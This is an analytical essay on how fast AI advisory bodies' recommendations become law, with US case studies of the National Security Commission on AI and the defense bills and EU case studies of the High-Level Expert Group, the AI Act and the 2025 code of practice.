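# How quickly advisory research bodies can turn AI risk analysis into enacted policy

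## The steps from risk analysis to law, and how to time them

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually have help working out its risks from advisory bodies, which analyse a problem and recommend policy but have no power to make it. These bodies include think tanks, temporary commissions and panels of scientists. Since about 2018 they have produced a great deal of advice on AI. Some of it became law within months, some took years, and much of it never became law.

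AI is changing fast enough that a law that takes three years to pass will govern systems quite unlike the ones its advisers studied. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

### Who asks for advice, and who must answer it

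An independent think tank can study a question without being asked by government. It or its funders choose the questions, and ministers have no obligation to respond. Some organisations are harder to classify as independent. *Think tanks and impact* (2025), On Think Tanks' account of a conference on the sector, reports that Brazil's Institute for Applied Economic Research is funded by the government and has a quarter of its staff on secondment to ministries. Its researchers advise from inside government, which is different work from sending it reports.

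A legislature or government creates a chartered commission with a set task and an end date, as the US Congress did with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The charter usually requires the commission to report by a certain date but seldom requires anyone to act on the report. A commission chartered by a legislature still has an advantage, because the people who asked for its advice can vote it into law.

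Presidents, governors and the European Commission also convene expert groups. These groups advise the office that convened them, which can often draft a bill, issue an order or sign a statute. The office has no legal duty to follow their advice, though ignoring a panel it chose is somewhat embarrassing.

Many governments jointly request an international scientific assessment, and no single government is obliged to respond to it. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main example in AI. World leaders mandated it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote the report, had full discretion over its content and made no specific policy recommendations. The lack of recommendations probably makes the report easier for such a range of governments to accept,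 but it also means the report contains nothing a parliament could simply enact.

### Six steps and two times

The process that leads from a concern to a legal penalty has six steps. First, someone identifies a risk. Second, an advisory body publishes a recommendation. To time the process, we need a recommendation specific enough that a reader could later check whether a law contains it. "Developers should report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days" is specific enough, while "Governments should take AI safety seriously" is too vague.

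Next, a legislator's staff or a ministry's lawyers usually draft the legal text, though sometimes an outside body writes a bill and offers it to legislators, which is called model legislation. Enactment comes when an executive signs a statute, a parliament finally adopts it, or an agency or president issues a rule or order. The duties often take effect only months or years later, on the effective date. Enforcement comes last, when a regulator or court first applies the rule to somebody.

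Real cases don't always follow this sequence. An executive order skips the legislature, and some bills are drafted before the supporting advice is published. A government can also adopt a policy and then fail to get the result it wanted. For this reason, Signé (2026) separates adoption from implementation in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review of research on how policies get made.

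Two measures are enough for most purposes. *Advice-to-enactment time* runs from the publication of a specific recommendation to the enactment of a rule that reflects it. *Enactment-to-effect time* runs from enactment to the date the main duties take effect.

An invented case shows why the definitions are needed. In March 2021, a think tank warns that AI developers are hiding serious accidents. In June 2022, it recommends the 15-day reporting duty. A legislator introduces a bill in January 2023. The think tank reissues its recommendation with light edits in May 2024, the governor signs the bill in September 2024, and the duty binds developers from January 2026.

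| Clock starts at | Months to signature | Months until the duty binds |
|---|---|---|
| First warning, March 2021 | 42 | 58 |
| Specific recommendation, June 2022 | 27 | 43 |
| Bill introduced, January 2023 | 20 | 36 |
| Reissued recommendation, May 2024 | 4 | 20 |

So the same law took 4 months or 58, depending on how the time is measured. A think tank writing to its donors would prefer the shorter figure, while a critic of the legislature would prefer the longer one.

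Under the definitions above, the advice-to-enactment time is 27 months and the enactment-to-effect time is 16. The first period starts with the earliest version of the advice that contains the specific proposal, even if the body repeats it later. It can't start with the 2021 warning, which contained nothing a legislator could have enacted, or with the bill, because somebody had already taken the advice by then. People can still disagree about how specific a proposal must be, but this rule stops them from choosing whichever date makes them look best.

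### Two ways to get the answer wrong

A law may resemble a think tank's advice without having come from it. The legislators may have read the think tank's paper, but it's also possible that both borrowed from an older statute or separately arrived at the same obvious remedy. On Think Tanks lists several reasons why governments adopt an idea that are unrelated to the think tank promoting it, including political expediency, economic shifts, international trends and timing. It also reports that 70% of the think tanks in a 2025 survey claimed direct influence on policy, but this figure is self-reported by organisations with a strong incentive to claim influence.

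Better evidence of a link can come from a sponsor who names the source of a bill, a drafter who describes how the text came about, or an unusual phrase that appears in both the report and the statute. Any of these makes a link plausible, but none proves that the law would have failed without the advice. If there was no link, the time from advice to enactment doesn't measure how quickly advice becomes law.

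The other difficulty is that enacted advice is much easier to find than forgotten advice. Damien King, who runs a research institute in Jamaica, told the conference about a minister who enthusiastically endorsed one of its reports but carried out none of the recommendations over the next seven years. Someone tracing enacted laws back to their origins would miss that report.

The effect on the numbers can be large. Suppose advisory bodies publish ten recommendations on the same day. Legislatures enact three of them, after one, two and three years, and the other seven are still not law after six years. A researcher who starts with the three laws finds an average delay of two years, while one who starts with all ten recommendations finds that most have waited six years and may never be enacted. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows how quickly advice becomes law. Keeping the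 unenacted recommendations in the data, with the time each has waited so far, partly corrects the problem. Even then, researchers can't count any of them as a permanent failure, because old ideas sometimes resurface.

### Why law lags, and why it sometimes moves fast

Scholars of technology policy use the term *pacing problem* for the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in nearly those words in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). He had made the argument at greater length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). There he wrote that the mismatch leaves some problems under obsolete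 rules and others with no meaningful oversight. The chapter divides the problem into two parts. The first is that lawmakers write rules as if circumstances will not change. In 1990 the US Congress set penalties for smoggy states according to how far each state missed the then-current ozone standard, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and repair followed. The second part is that legal institutions are themselves slowing down. Legislatures reach only a few issues each session, agencies must produce ever more analysis to defend a new rule, and courts follow precedent by design.

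The claim that technology is accelerating has stronger support than the claim that law is slowing. For technology, Marchant and colleagues cite transistor counts, patent filings and a public database of DNA sequences that grew from 606 entries in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. For law, they give examples, and their chapter concedes that researchers still dispute how much rulemaking has slowed and why. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because doubling the number of transistors doesn't require doubling the number of statutes, and a well-drafted legal duty can still work after many generations of the product it covers. The pacing problem does show that a rule's wording matters as well as its timing.

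A second idea, the *Collingridge dilemma*, explains why acting sooner is no simple fix. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Croy (1996) quotes him in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, decades later, other technologies had come to depend on the car. His answer was to favour decisions that can be reversed quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma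 tend to neglect other parts of his answer, such as keeping several technical options open so that society does not depend on any of them.

Croy reasonably objects that reversibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some forecast of the harm, which Collingridge said nobody has in the early days. If no one in 1908 could foresee the smog, no one could have priced the equipment to monitor it. Croy concludes that for most technologies, partial prediction is possible and worth improving. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, supports this view. It reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but far from crippling. Control worked well where a new technology caused harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, and where engineers could build caution into a small number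 of facilities, as with aircraft and nuclear plants.

According to the same article, control is harder where the technology is a diffuse, expansive and weakly defined set of capabilities. That description seems to fit general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for policymakers, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may expose society to serious harm. Advisory bodies' earliest advice will therefore tend to be vague about the harm, while their best-evidenced advice will tend to come when an industry has something to lose from it.

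Neither idea explains why some proposals pass quickly. The usual source for that is the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* described policymaking as three separate streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, analysts develop proposals. The third is politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A proposal gets its chance when the three meet in a *policy window*, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. A crisis or a persistent advocate can open one. In the United States, some windows open on a timetable, because Congress passes certain bills every year, most notably the National Defense Authorization Act, and members attach other measures to these must-pass bills.

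Kingdon's account suggests that much of the time between advice and enactment may be spent waiting for a window to open. A report's proposal can go unused for three years and then become law in six weeks, and another body that publishes the same proposal a month before the window opens will seem to have been much faster. Missing the window is also a serious setback because, as Marchant and colleagues note, a legislature that has dealt with an issue may not return to it for years or even decades.

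Later researchers have qualified the theory in ways that matter for AI. Signé reports work that divides the window in two: an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, in which the proposal must survive vetoes and win enough party votes. Many AI bills have passed the first window but failed in the second. Whether a disaster opens a window depends on how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. In one study in the review, social media discussion of AI led the attention of US policymakers on economics but not on ethics. A longstanding criticism of Kingdon's framework is that it can fit any outcome, because after a law passes one can always say that a window must have been open. To guard against this, analysts can look for signs of a window that don't depend on the outcome, such as a scandal, a change of government or a fixed legislative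 deadline.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Many proposals for AI law apply only to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier model of 2023 is ordinary a few years later, and a company can't easily tell from a word like "capable" whether a law covers it. Several laws therefore use a numerical threshold instead.

The number is a *compute threshold*, the amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply. Computation is measured by counting the simple arithmetic operations performed during training. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many, so developers use many thousands of specialised chips at once. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters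 (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each word or word fragment in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion fragments would take just over 10^26 operations.

Legislators like this measure for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, an inspector can check it against records of chip use, and a small firm can be confident that it falls below the threshold. But compute is an input to training and doesn't directly measure danger, which is the law's concern. Two models trained with the same compute can have quite different capabilities, especially now that, as Bengio and colleagues observe, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A threshold written into a statute may also no longer cover the right models when the duties take effect. Congress took a similar risk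 with its ozone figure of 0.12 parts per million, which lasted seven years.

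## The US National Security Commission on AI and the annual defense bill, 2018 to 2022

Congress sought outside advice on AI well before anyone proposed a compute threshold. In August 2018 it passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019, the yearly bill that sets policy for the US military. Section 1051 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress and the administration would choose its fifteen members. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) described the commission's mandate as broad. The commissioners had to consider the risks of using AI in war, what such uses meant for international law, the ethics of AI in national security, and how the United States could stay ahead in the technology.

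Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other commissioners included Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who led AI work at Google's cloud division. Others came from public service, including Jason Matheny, who had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, and Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator.

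### Advice on the budget's timetable

The commission began work in spring 2019 and published an interim report that November. The report contained seven principles and 27 "preliminary judgments", for example that leadership in AI is a national security priority. None of these was a proposal that legislators could enact, so the time from advice to enactment can't be measured from this report.

The final report was due in March 2021, but the commissioners decided not to wait for it. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (March 2020) announced that they would release recommendations every quarter, as soon as they were confident in them. It cited the pace of AI development, the geopolitical situation, and the 2020 timetable for budgets and defense legislation. NSCAI's *Final Report* later compared assessing AI at a single point in time to trying "to catch lightning in a bottle".

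The timetable was probably the most important reason. The president had just sent Congress a budget request, and the committees were about to draft the defense bill for fiscal 2021. Advice that arrived in March 2021 would have come months too late for that bill.

The commission also published draft bill text with its recommendations, in an appendix to the March memo. The staff described the text as their best effort, intended it mainly for the NDAA, and left the final drafting to Congress's own lawyers. Another appendix set out how much money each agency should get.

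By June, a House subcommittee's draft already included one of the changes the commission wanted, Breaking Defense (2020) reported. President Trump vetoed the finished bill, but Congress overrode the veto and the act became law on 1 January 2021, as Kapp, Mendez and Torreon record in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*. Most vetoed bills never become law, but this one was enacted only about nine months after the commission's memo.

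### Three recommendations and what became of them

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was the Pentagon office responsible for bringing AI into use across the armed services. Its director reported to the department's chief information officer. The commission thought a young office needed stronger backing to win the services' cooperation, and recommended that the director report to the Secretary of Defense, who could delegate the job to the Deputy Secretary but no lower. Section 232 of the act had the director report to the Deputy Secretary instead, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. Work said at a Pentagon briefing in April 2021 that the new reporting line was in place, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*. The change took nine months to enact and at most about three more to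 take effect.

The change was also easy to ask for, since it cost almost nothing and altered one line on an organisation chart. Congress had done the same for another Pentagon office, the Strategic Capabilities Office, in the previous year's defense bill, a precedent the commission cited. The commission's advice very likely prompted the change, but Congress might have made it anyway.

The steering committee on emerging technology is a less successful example. The commission wanted three officials to chair it jointly: the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence. They would assess threats from technologies such as AI and quantum computing and direct money towards a response. The Pentagon had dissolved a similar panel in 2018. The commission acknowledged that the departments could set up a new one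 without legislation, but it wanted a statute so that the committee would survive changes of leadership.

Section 236 of the act clearly draws on the commission's draft. A summary on the forum GreaterWrong, *DOD: Steering committee on emerging technology*, describes the committee's task as a strategy for "organizational change, concept and capability development, and technology investments", and the same words appear in the March memo. The commission's draft created the committee outright, with no expiry date. Section 236 only permits the Secretary of Defense to create it, which the Pentagon could already do, and sets an expiry date of 1 October 2024, less than four years after the act passed. In his April 2021 briefing, Work was still calling the committee "the next step".

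So the recommendation whose wording is easiest to trace in the statute produced the weakest rule. It seems fairer to call this a partial adoption than a success in nine months, which is how someone who searched the act for the commission's phrases would record it.

The commission's proposal for a National AI Research Resource was more ambitious. University researchers could not afford the computing power and data that large companies had, so a shared national facility would offer them both through the cloud. The commission asked Congress for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot. A task force under the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office would start work within 30 days of enactment and produce a roadmap within 180 days. An agency would then run the pilot.

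Others had the same idea at about the same time. A footnote in the March memo cites a similar proposal from 22 universities, led by Stanford. Members of Congress also had a bill to create the task force, which the House Armed Services Committee included in its version of the NDAA, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Armed Services Committee Proposes $740.5B NDAA*. The commission deserves some of the credit for what followed, but it is hard to say how much.

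Congress enacted the task force without the pilot. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, directs twelve members to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of the resource and propose a roadmap. The commission had considered feasibility settled and wanted to start building. RTInsights' *National AI Research Resource Task Force Forms* (2021) reported the group's formation that June, more than five months after enactment. The task force delivered its final roadmap in January 2023, and the NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 under a presidential executive order.

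That was 46 months after the commission's memo, and the pilot still lacked a permanent basis in law. A bill in the 2025–2026 U.S. Congress would provide one by adding the resource to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which also created the task force. If creating the task force counts as enactment, the recommendation was enacted in nine months; if not, it has been pending since 2020. The second answer better fits the definition of advice-to-enactment time for the resource itself, because the 2020 act ordered a study of the resource but didn't create it.

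The delay also reduced what the proposal could achieve. In 2020 the commission estimated that the computing for a leading model cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. By the time the pilot opened in 2024, companies were spending tens of millions on a single frontier model. A facility that might have kept universities near the frontier in 2020 would by then have needed a far larger budget.

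### How much of the advice Congress adopted

Tara Rigler, a former spokesperson for the commission, told The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the fiscal 2021 act. The commission gave the number as "over 19", according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. Both figures come from the commission's side, and neither source gives the number of recommendations Congress turned down. The March memo had dozens of recommendations. The commission's second memo of the year, NSCAI (2020), came in July, after the House committee had approved its bill, and contained 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*.

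A count of this kind also gives equal weight to very unequal results. The change to the reporting line would presumably count as one recommendation, and so might the steering committee, which the law did not require anyone to create. The commission wanted Congress to double funding for non-defense AI research to about $2 billion in fiscal 2021, and The Batch lists funding for such research among the adopted items. But the NDAA only authorises spending, and Congress has to provide the money through separate appropriations bills, so a funding recommendation can become law without any money being provided.

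The commission published its final report on schedule in March 2021. The report's sixteen chapters included detailed plans for agencies and more draft legislation. VentureBeat reported that it called for a $40 billion investment in AI research and development. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, told Defense Daily that the commission had about six months left to promote its proposals and would concentrate on getting some into the next NDAA. The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021, almost three months before that act became law on 27 December. A temporary commission can easily close before the vote it has been working towards, but Schmidt financed a private successor to this one, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Bajraktari ran.

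Congress did not adopt all of the commission's advice, but Section 247 of the fiscal 2022 act required the Secretary of Defense to report every year for two years on each of its recommendations to the department (ETO AGORA, *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). For each recommendation the Secretary intended to carry out, the report had to include a timeline and the resources needed. For the others, it had to explain why not. A Secretary could therefore comply fully by rejecting every recommendation and giving reasons.

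### Enacted but unfinished

The commission's March 2020 memo proposed faster hiring of AI specialists, annual AI training for the whole Defense Department, and a course for the staff who do the hiring. According to The Batch, the measures Congress adopted included training for human resources departments and testing recruits for computational thinking. The commission's final report still described the talent shortage as one of the greatest obstacles to the Pentagon being ready for AI by 2025.

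In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Defense Department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. The department had defined some AI roles, but it had not made anyone responsible for the remaining steps, such as labelling those roles in its personnel databases, and had no timeline for finishing them. GAO made three recommendations. The department later estimated that it would finish carrying out the first by March 2027, seven years after the commission's memo. As of September 2025, all three were still open, although the department had partly addressed one.

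GAO found that the department can't count its AI specialists, so the department will struggle to tell whether a law meant to help it hire them is working. GAO did not check the commission's enacted recommendations one by one, so the audit is not evidence that any particular section of the law failed.

Another group kept score of its own advice. The Future of Defense Task Force was a bipartisan group of House Armed Services Committee members that published 14 recommendations, divided into 55 parts, in September 2020. Its members could vote on the defense bill themselves, an advantage no think tank has. In an implementation report eighteen months later, the Future of Defense Task Force (2022) gave these results:

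| Progress by March 2022 | Parts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or nearly fully implemented | 14 | 25% |
| Partly implemented or started | 34 | 62% |
| No progress, or significant barriers | 7 | 13% |

This scorecard is more useful than the commission's figure of 19 because it includes the failures, but its grades are generous. A recommendation could count as partly implemented if legislation was on its way, and as started if there was a significant effort to begin. The seven achievements that the Task Force singled out were also rather bureaucratic. They included two pilot programmes, a report, a strategy and two new commissions to provide further advice.

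### Who gained, and which advice passed

Some of the commissioners worked for companies that stood to profit from their recommendations. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing, and the commission proposed that the research resource use public-private partnerships and avoid the start-up costs of a government-run data centre. In April 2021 Work urged the Pentagon to give priority to commercial AI products, especially for back-office tasks, and to spend about $8 billion a year on AI research and development.

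According to VentureBeat, commissioners Moore and Horvitz abstained from two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest. The report stresses that the commissioners reached consensus across party lines, held five public plenary sessions and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. Some of this openness was involuntary, because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had sued for access to the commission's records and meetings and won.

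Abstaining from two chapters is a fairly small remedy when a company stands to gain from the report's main message, that the government should buy and fund far more AI. But in 2018 it would have been hard to find people who had run large AI projects and had no stake in the industry. The recommendations may still be right, but the conflict of interest is a good reason to examine them closely.

A more serious limitation for AI risk work is that the advice Congress enacted was mostly about adopting AI. The new reporting line was meant to speed up the military's use of AI, and the research resource was meant to produce more AI. The Batch describes critics who feared that such advice would feed an arms race. The commission did make recommendations about risk in March 2020, when it proposed ethics training, better records of how engineers build AI systems, and a review of whether agencies consulted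 the right experts when buying them. Congress enacted something close to that review in section 235 of the fiscal 2021 act, which told the Pentagon to assess whether it could ensure that the AI it acquired was ethically and responsibly developed, but didn't limit what the Pentagon could use.

The final report went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) welcomed these proposals, but EPIC had also urged the commission to propose limits on the use of AI for Congress to enact, and the report contained none. The commission's best-known restrictive advice, on exports of chipmaking technology, was mainly a matter for the executive branch. The nine months Congress took over the fiscal 2021 act are therefore good evidence of how fast it can direct the government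 to use AI, but only weak evidence of how fast it could impose restrictions.

The defense bill can carry measures on risk as well. Past versions have restricted government purchases from Huawei, and the fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). One of them requires the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It is to prepare for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, and to recommend guardrails. This time Congress made the committee compulsory and set a deadline of 1 April 2026.

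But the act gives the committee no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the members might meet only three or four times before their report is due on 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026, they found no public evidence that the committee existed. The act also gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to apply it to the major systems it uses. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the Pentagon may well replace some of those systems before assessing them.

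## The EU expert group and the AI Act, 2018 to 2026

The European Union has no yearly bill like the US defense act, so its AI advisers had to wait for a law written specifically for AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend each draft until they agree on one text.

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from universities, business and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations that June, according to the official page for its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission then published a white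 paper, a discussion document setting out options for a law, and later proposed the AI Act. The dates of the proposal and the political agreement come from the *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024), and the date of signature comes from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission appoints the group | 14 June 2018 | – |
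| Ethics guidelines | 8 April 2019 | 10 |
| Policy recommendations | 26 June 2019 | 3 |
| White paper | 19 February 2020 | 8 |
| Proposal for the AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 14 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 32 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 6 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 2 |

The Act took about 38 months to get from proposal to signature, which counts as enactment here, and about 39 to enter into force. The expert group's policy recommendations came 22 months before the proposal, so it took almost exactly 60 months to get from the recommendations to enactment.

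### The argument over red lines

Two members of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After holding workshops, they proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are machines. The published guidelines contained neither the phrase "red lines" nor the word "non-negotiable". Klöver and Fanta reconstructed these events in *No red lines* from interviews with members.

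Metzinger blamed the industry representatives. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies and three more from lobby associations, while only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, told them that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group for large technology firms, had made sure the phrase was removed. The Digitaleurope head declined to comment, so this account comes mostly from the losing side. But Metzinger had already complained before the guidelines appeared, calling the text "strongly industry-dominated" in slides for a panel that March (Metzinger, 2019).

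He later described such exercises as "ethics washing", meaning that companies prolong debate about ethics to delay or prevent binding law. Yet in the same op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

The group also cut a section on long-term risks, which had warned that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently of people. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but worth considering. Two other members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group kept a footnote noting that some members took superintelligence seriously as a long-term risk and that many others thought it unrealistic.

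Within three months, the group was planning red lines again. Its June recommendations included a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and a proposal to define red lines in dialogue with stakeholders, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a digest by the Dutch organisation ALLAI. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation with a member in the group, still complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations did too little to enforce human rights.

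The Act that followed five years later bans social scoring. It also bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists other remote identification as high-risk, so it is legal but regulated. Chatbots have to tell people that they are machines. The Act does not cover military AI, so it did not adopt the red line on autonomous weapons.

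Social scoring is the easiest of these to time because the group explicitly asked for a ban. Its advice-to-enactment time is 60 months, and its enactment-to-effect time is about eight months, since the ban took effect on 2 February 2025. It is less clear whether the group caused the ban. Citizen scoring in China was already notorious in Europe, and the Commission might well have banned the practice without being asked.

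### What the Commission kept

The ethics guidelines contained seven voluntary requirements for trustworthy AI, listed in eucrim's *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist*. People should be able to oversee an AI system, and somebody should be accountable for what it does. The system should be safe and technically sound, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment. Under the 2021 proposal, much of this list would become compulsory for high-risk systems. Producers would have to govern their data properly, document the system, keep records, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

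That covers most of the seven requirements fairly well. Fairness appears in the Act mainly as a duty to look for bias in the data, and environmental well-being is largely left to voluntary codes. The overlap doesn't prove that the group influenced the Act, since most of these ideas were common in AI ethics by 2019. But the European Commission describes the group's work as central to its approach and says the seven requirements guided the legislation. The Commission has some reason to flatter its own advisers, but advisers rarely get a more direct acknowledgement.

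Some of those advisers felt ignored. Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had produced the white paper without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results. Members read about it in the press. Their more expensive ideas, such as 720 new university chairs in AI ethics, had disappeared.

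The two accounts are compatible. Officials could use concepts the group had already published without consulting it again. They were also in a hurry, because Ursula von der Leyen, the new Commission president, had promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office in December 2019. The white paper came out about eighty days after she took office. In Kingdon's terms, the change of leadership had opened a policy window, and the guidelines were already available.

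The group also recommended, in June 2019, that new rules should depend on how risky an application was. The white paper adopted this principle but divided AI into high-risk and low-risk, partly by economic sector. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh objected that this was too crude, because software moves from one sector to another. The final Act has four levels of risk and classifies systems mostly by their use, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. This is closer to what they wanted, but many others also commented on the white paper, so their objection may not have been the reason for the change.

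Industry members interpreted the group's work differently. When the group finished in July 2020, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) wrote that it had found Europeans already well protected from harm and AI held back by a lack of skills, data and infrastructure. Industry members may have won the argument over the guidelines, but they did not stop the Commission from proposing the world's most extensive AI law nine months later.

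### ChatGPT and the rules for general-purpose models

Classifying AI by its use works well for a tool that sorts CVs but badly for a large language model, which can also write code and give medical advice, and whose developer may not know what customers do with it. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, was one of a few organisations that noticed the gap early, and from 2021 it asked for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states' governments, suggested a text that largely exempted these systems. France reversed this when it chaired the Council in 2022.

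EU lawmakers were therefore already discussing general-purpose AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but they had not treated it as urgent. The Council settled its position six days later and left most of the detail on general-purpose systems for the Commission to work out later. By June 2023 Parliament had written duties for the developers of these systems into its own version of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the chapter on general-purpose models came from the Council and Parliament.

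Outside researchers helped to fill it in:

- In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre, published a brief with dozens of signatories that opposed any exemption. It argued that developers should not be able to shift responsibility onto their customers with a legal disclaimer.
- In June 2023 a Stanford team led by Rishi Bommasani graded ten developers against Parliament's draft. None fully complied, but the team thought that they realistically could.
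- In September 2023 The Future Society, a think tank active in Brussels, proposed tiers, with heavier duties for the most capable models.

The Act nearly lost the rules again in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding duties for these models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The compromise reached on 8 December set two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws.

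This was quick by EU standards. Political agreement came 12 months after ChatGPT's release, and signature came after 18. The tiers took about nine months to enact after The Future Society's proposal, as fast as the American commission's best result. But that figure makes the think tank look more effective than it was, because the bill was already two and a half years old when the proposal arrived, and the Spanish government, which was chairing the Council by then, circulated its own version of tiers within weeks. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for the models to be covered before most politicians had heard of them, waited nearly three years.

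### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how. Legislators would have needed a long time to write the methods into the statute, and the details would have quickly become outdated. The Act instead provided for a code of practice, and the Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to draft it.

Thirteen experts, mostly academics, chaired the working groups, which first met on 30 September 2024 with nearly a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. The experts published drafts in November, December and March but missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. They released the final code on 10 July, a little over nine months after the first meeting. The duties it explains took effect 23 days later, on 2 August.

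The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks in particular, including loss of human control over AI. In 2019, a different group of EU experts had reduced much the same concern to a footnote.

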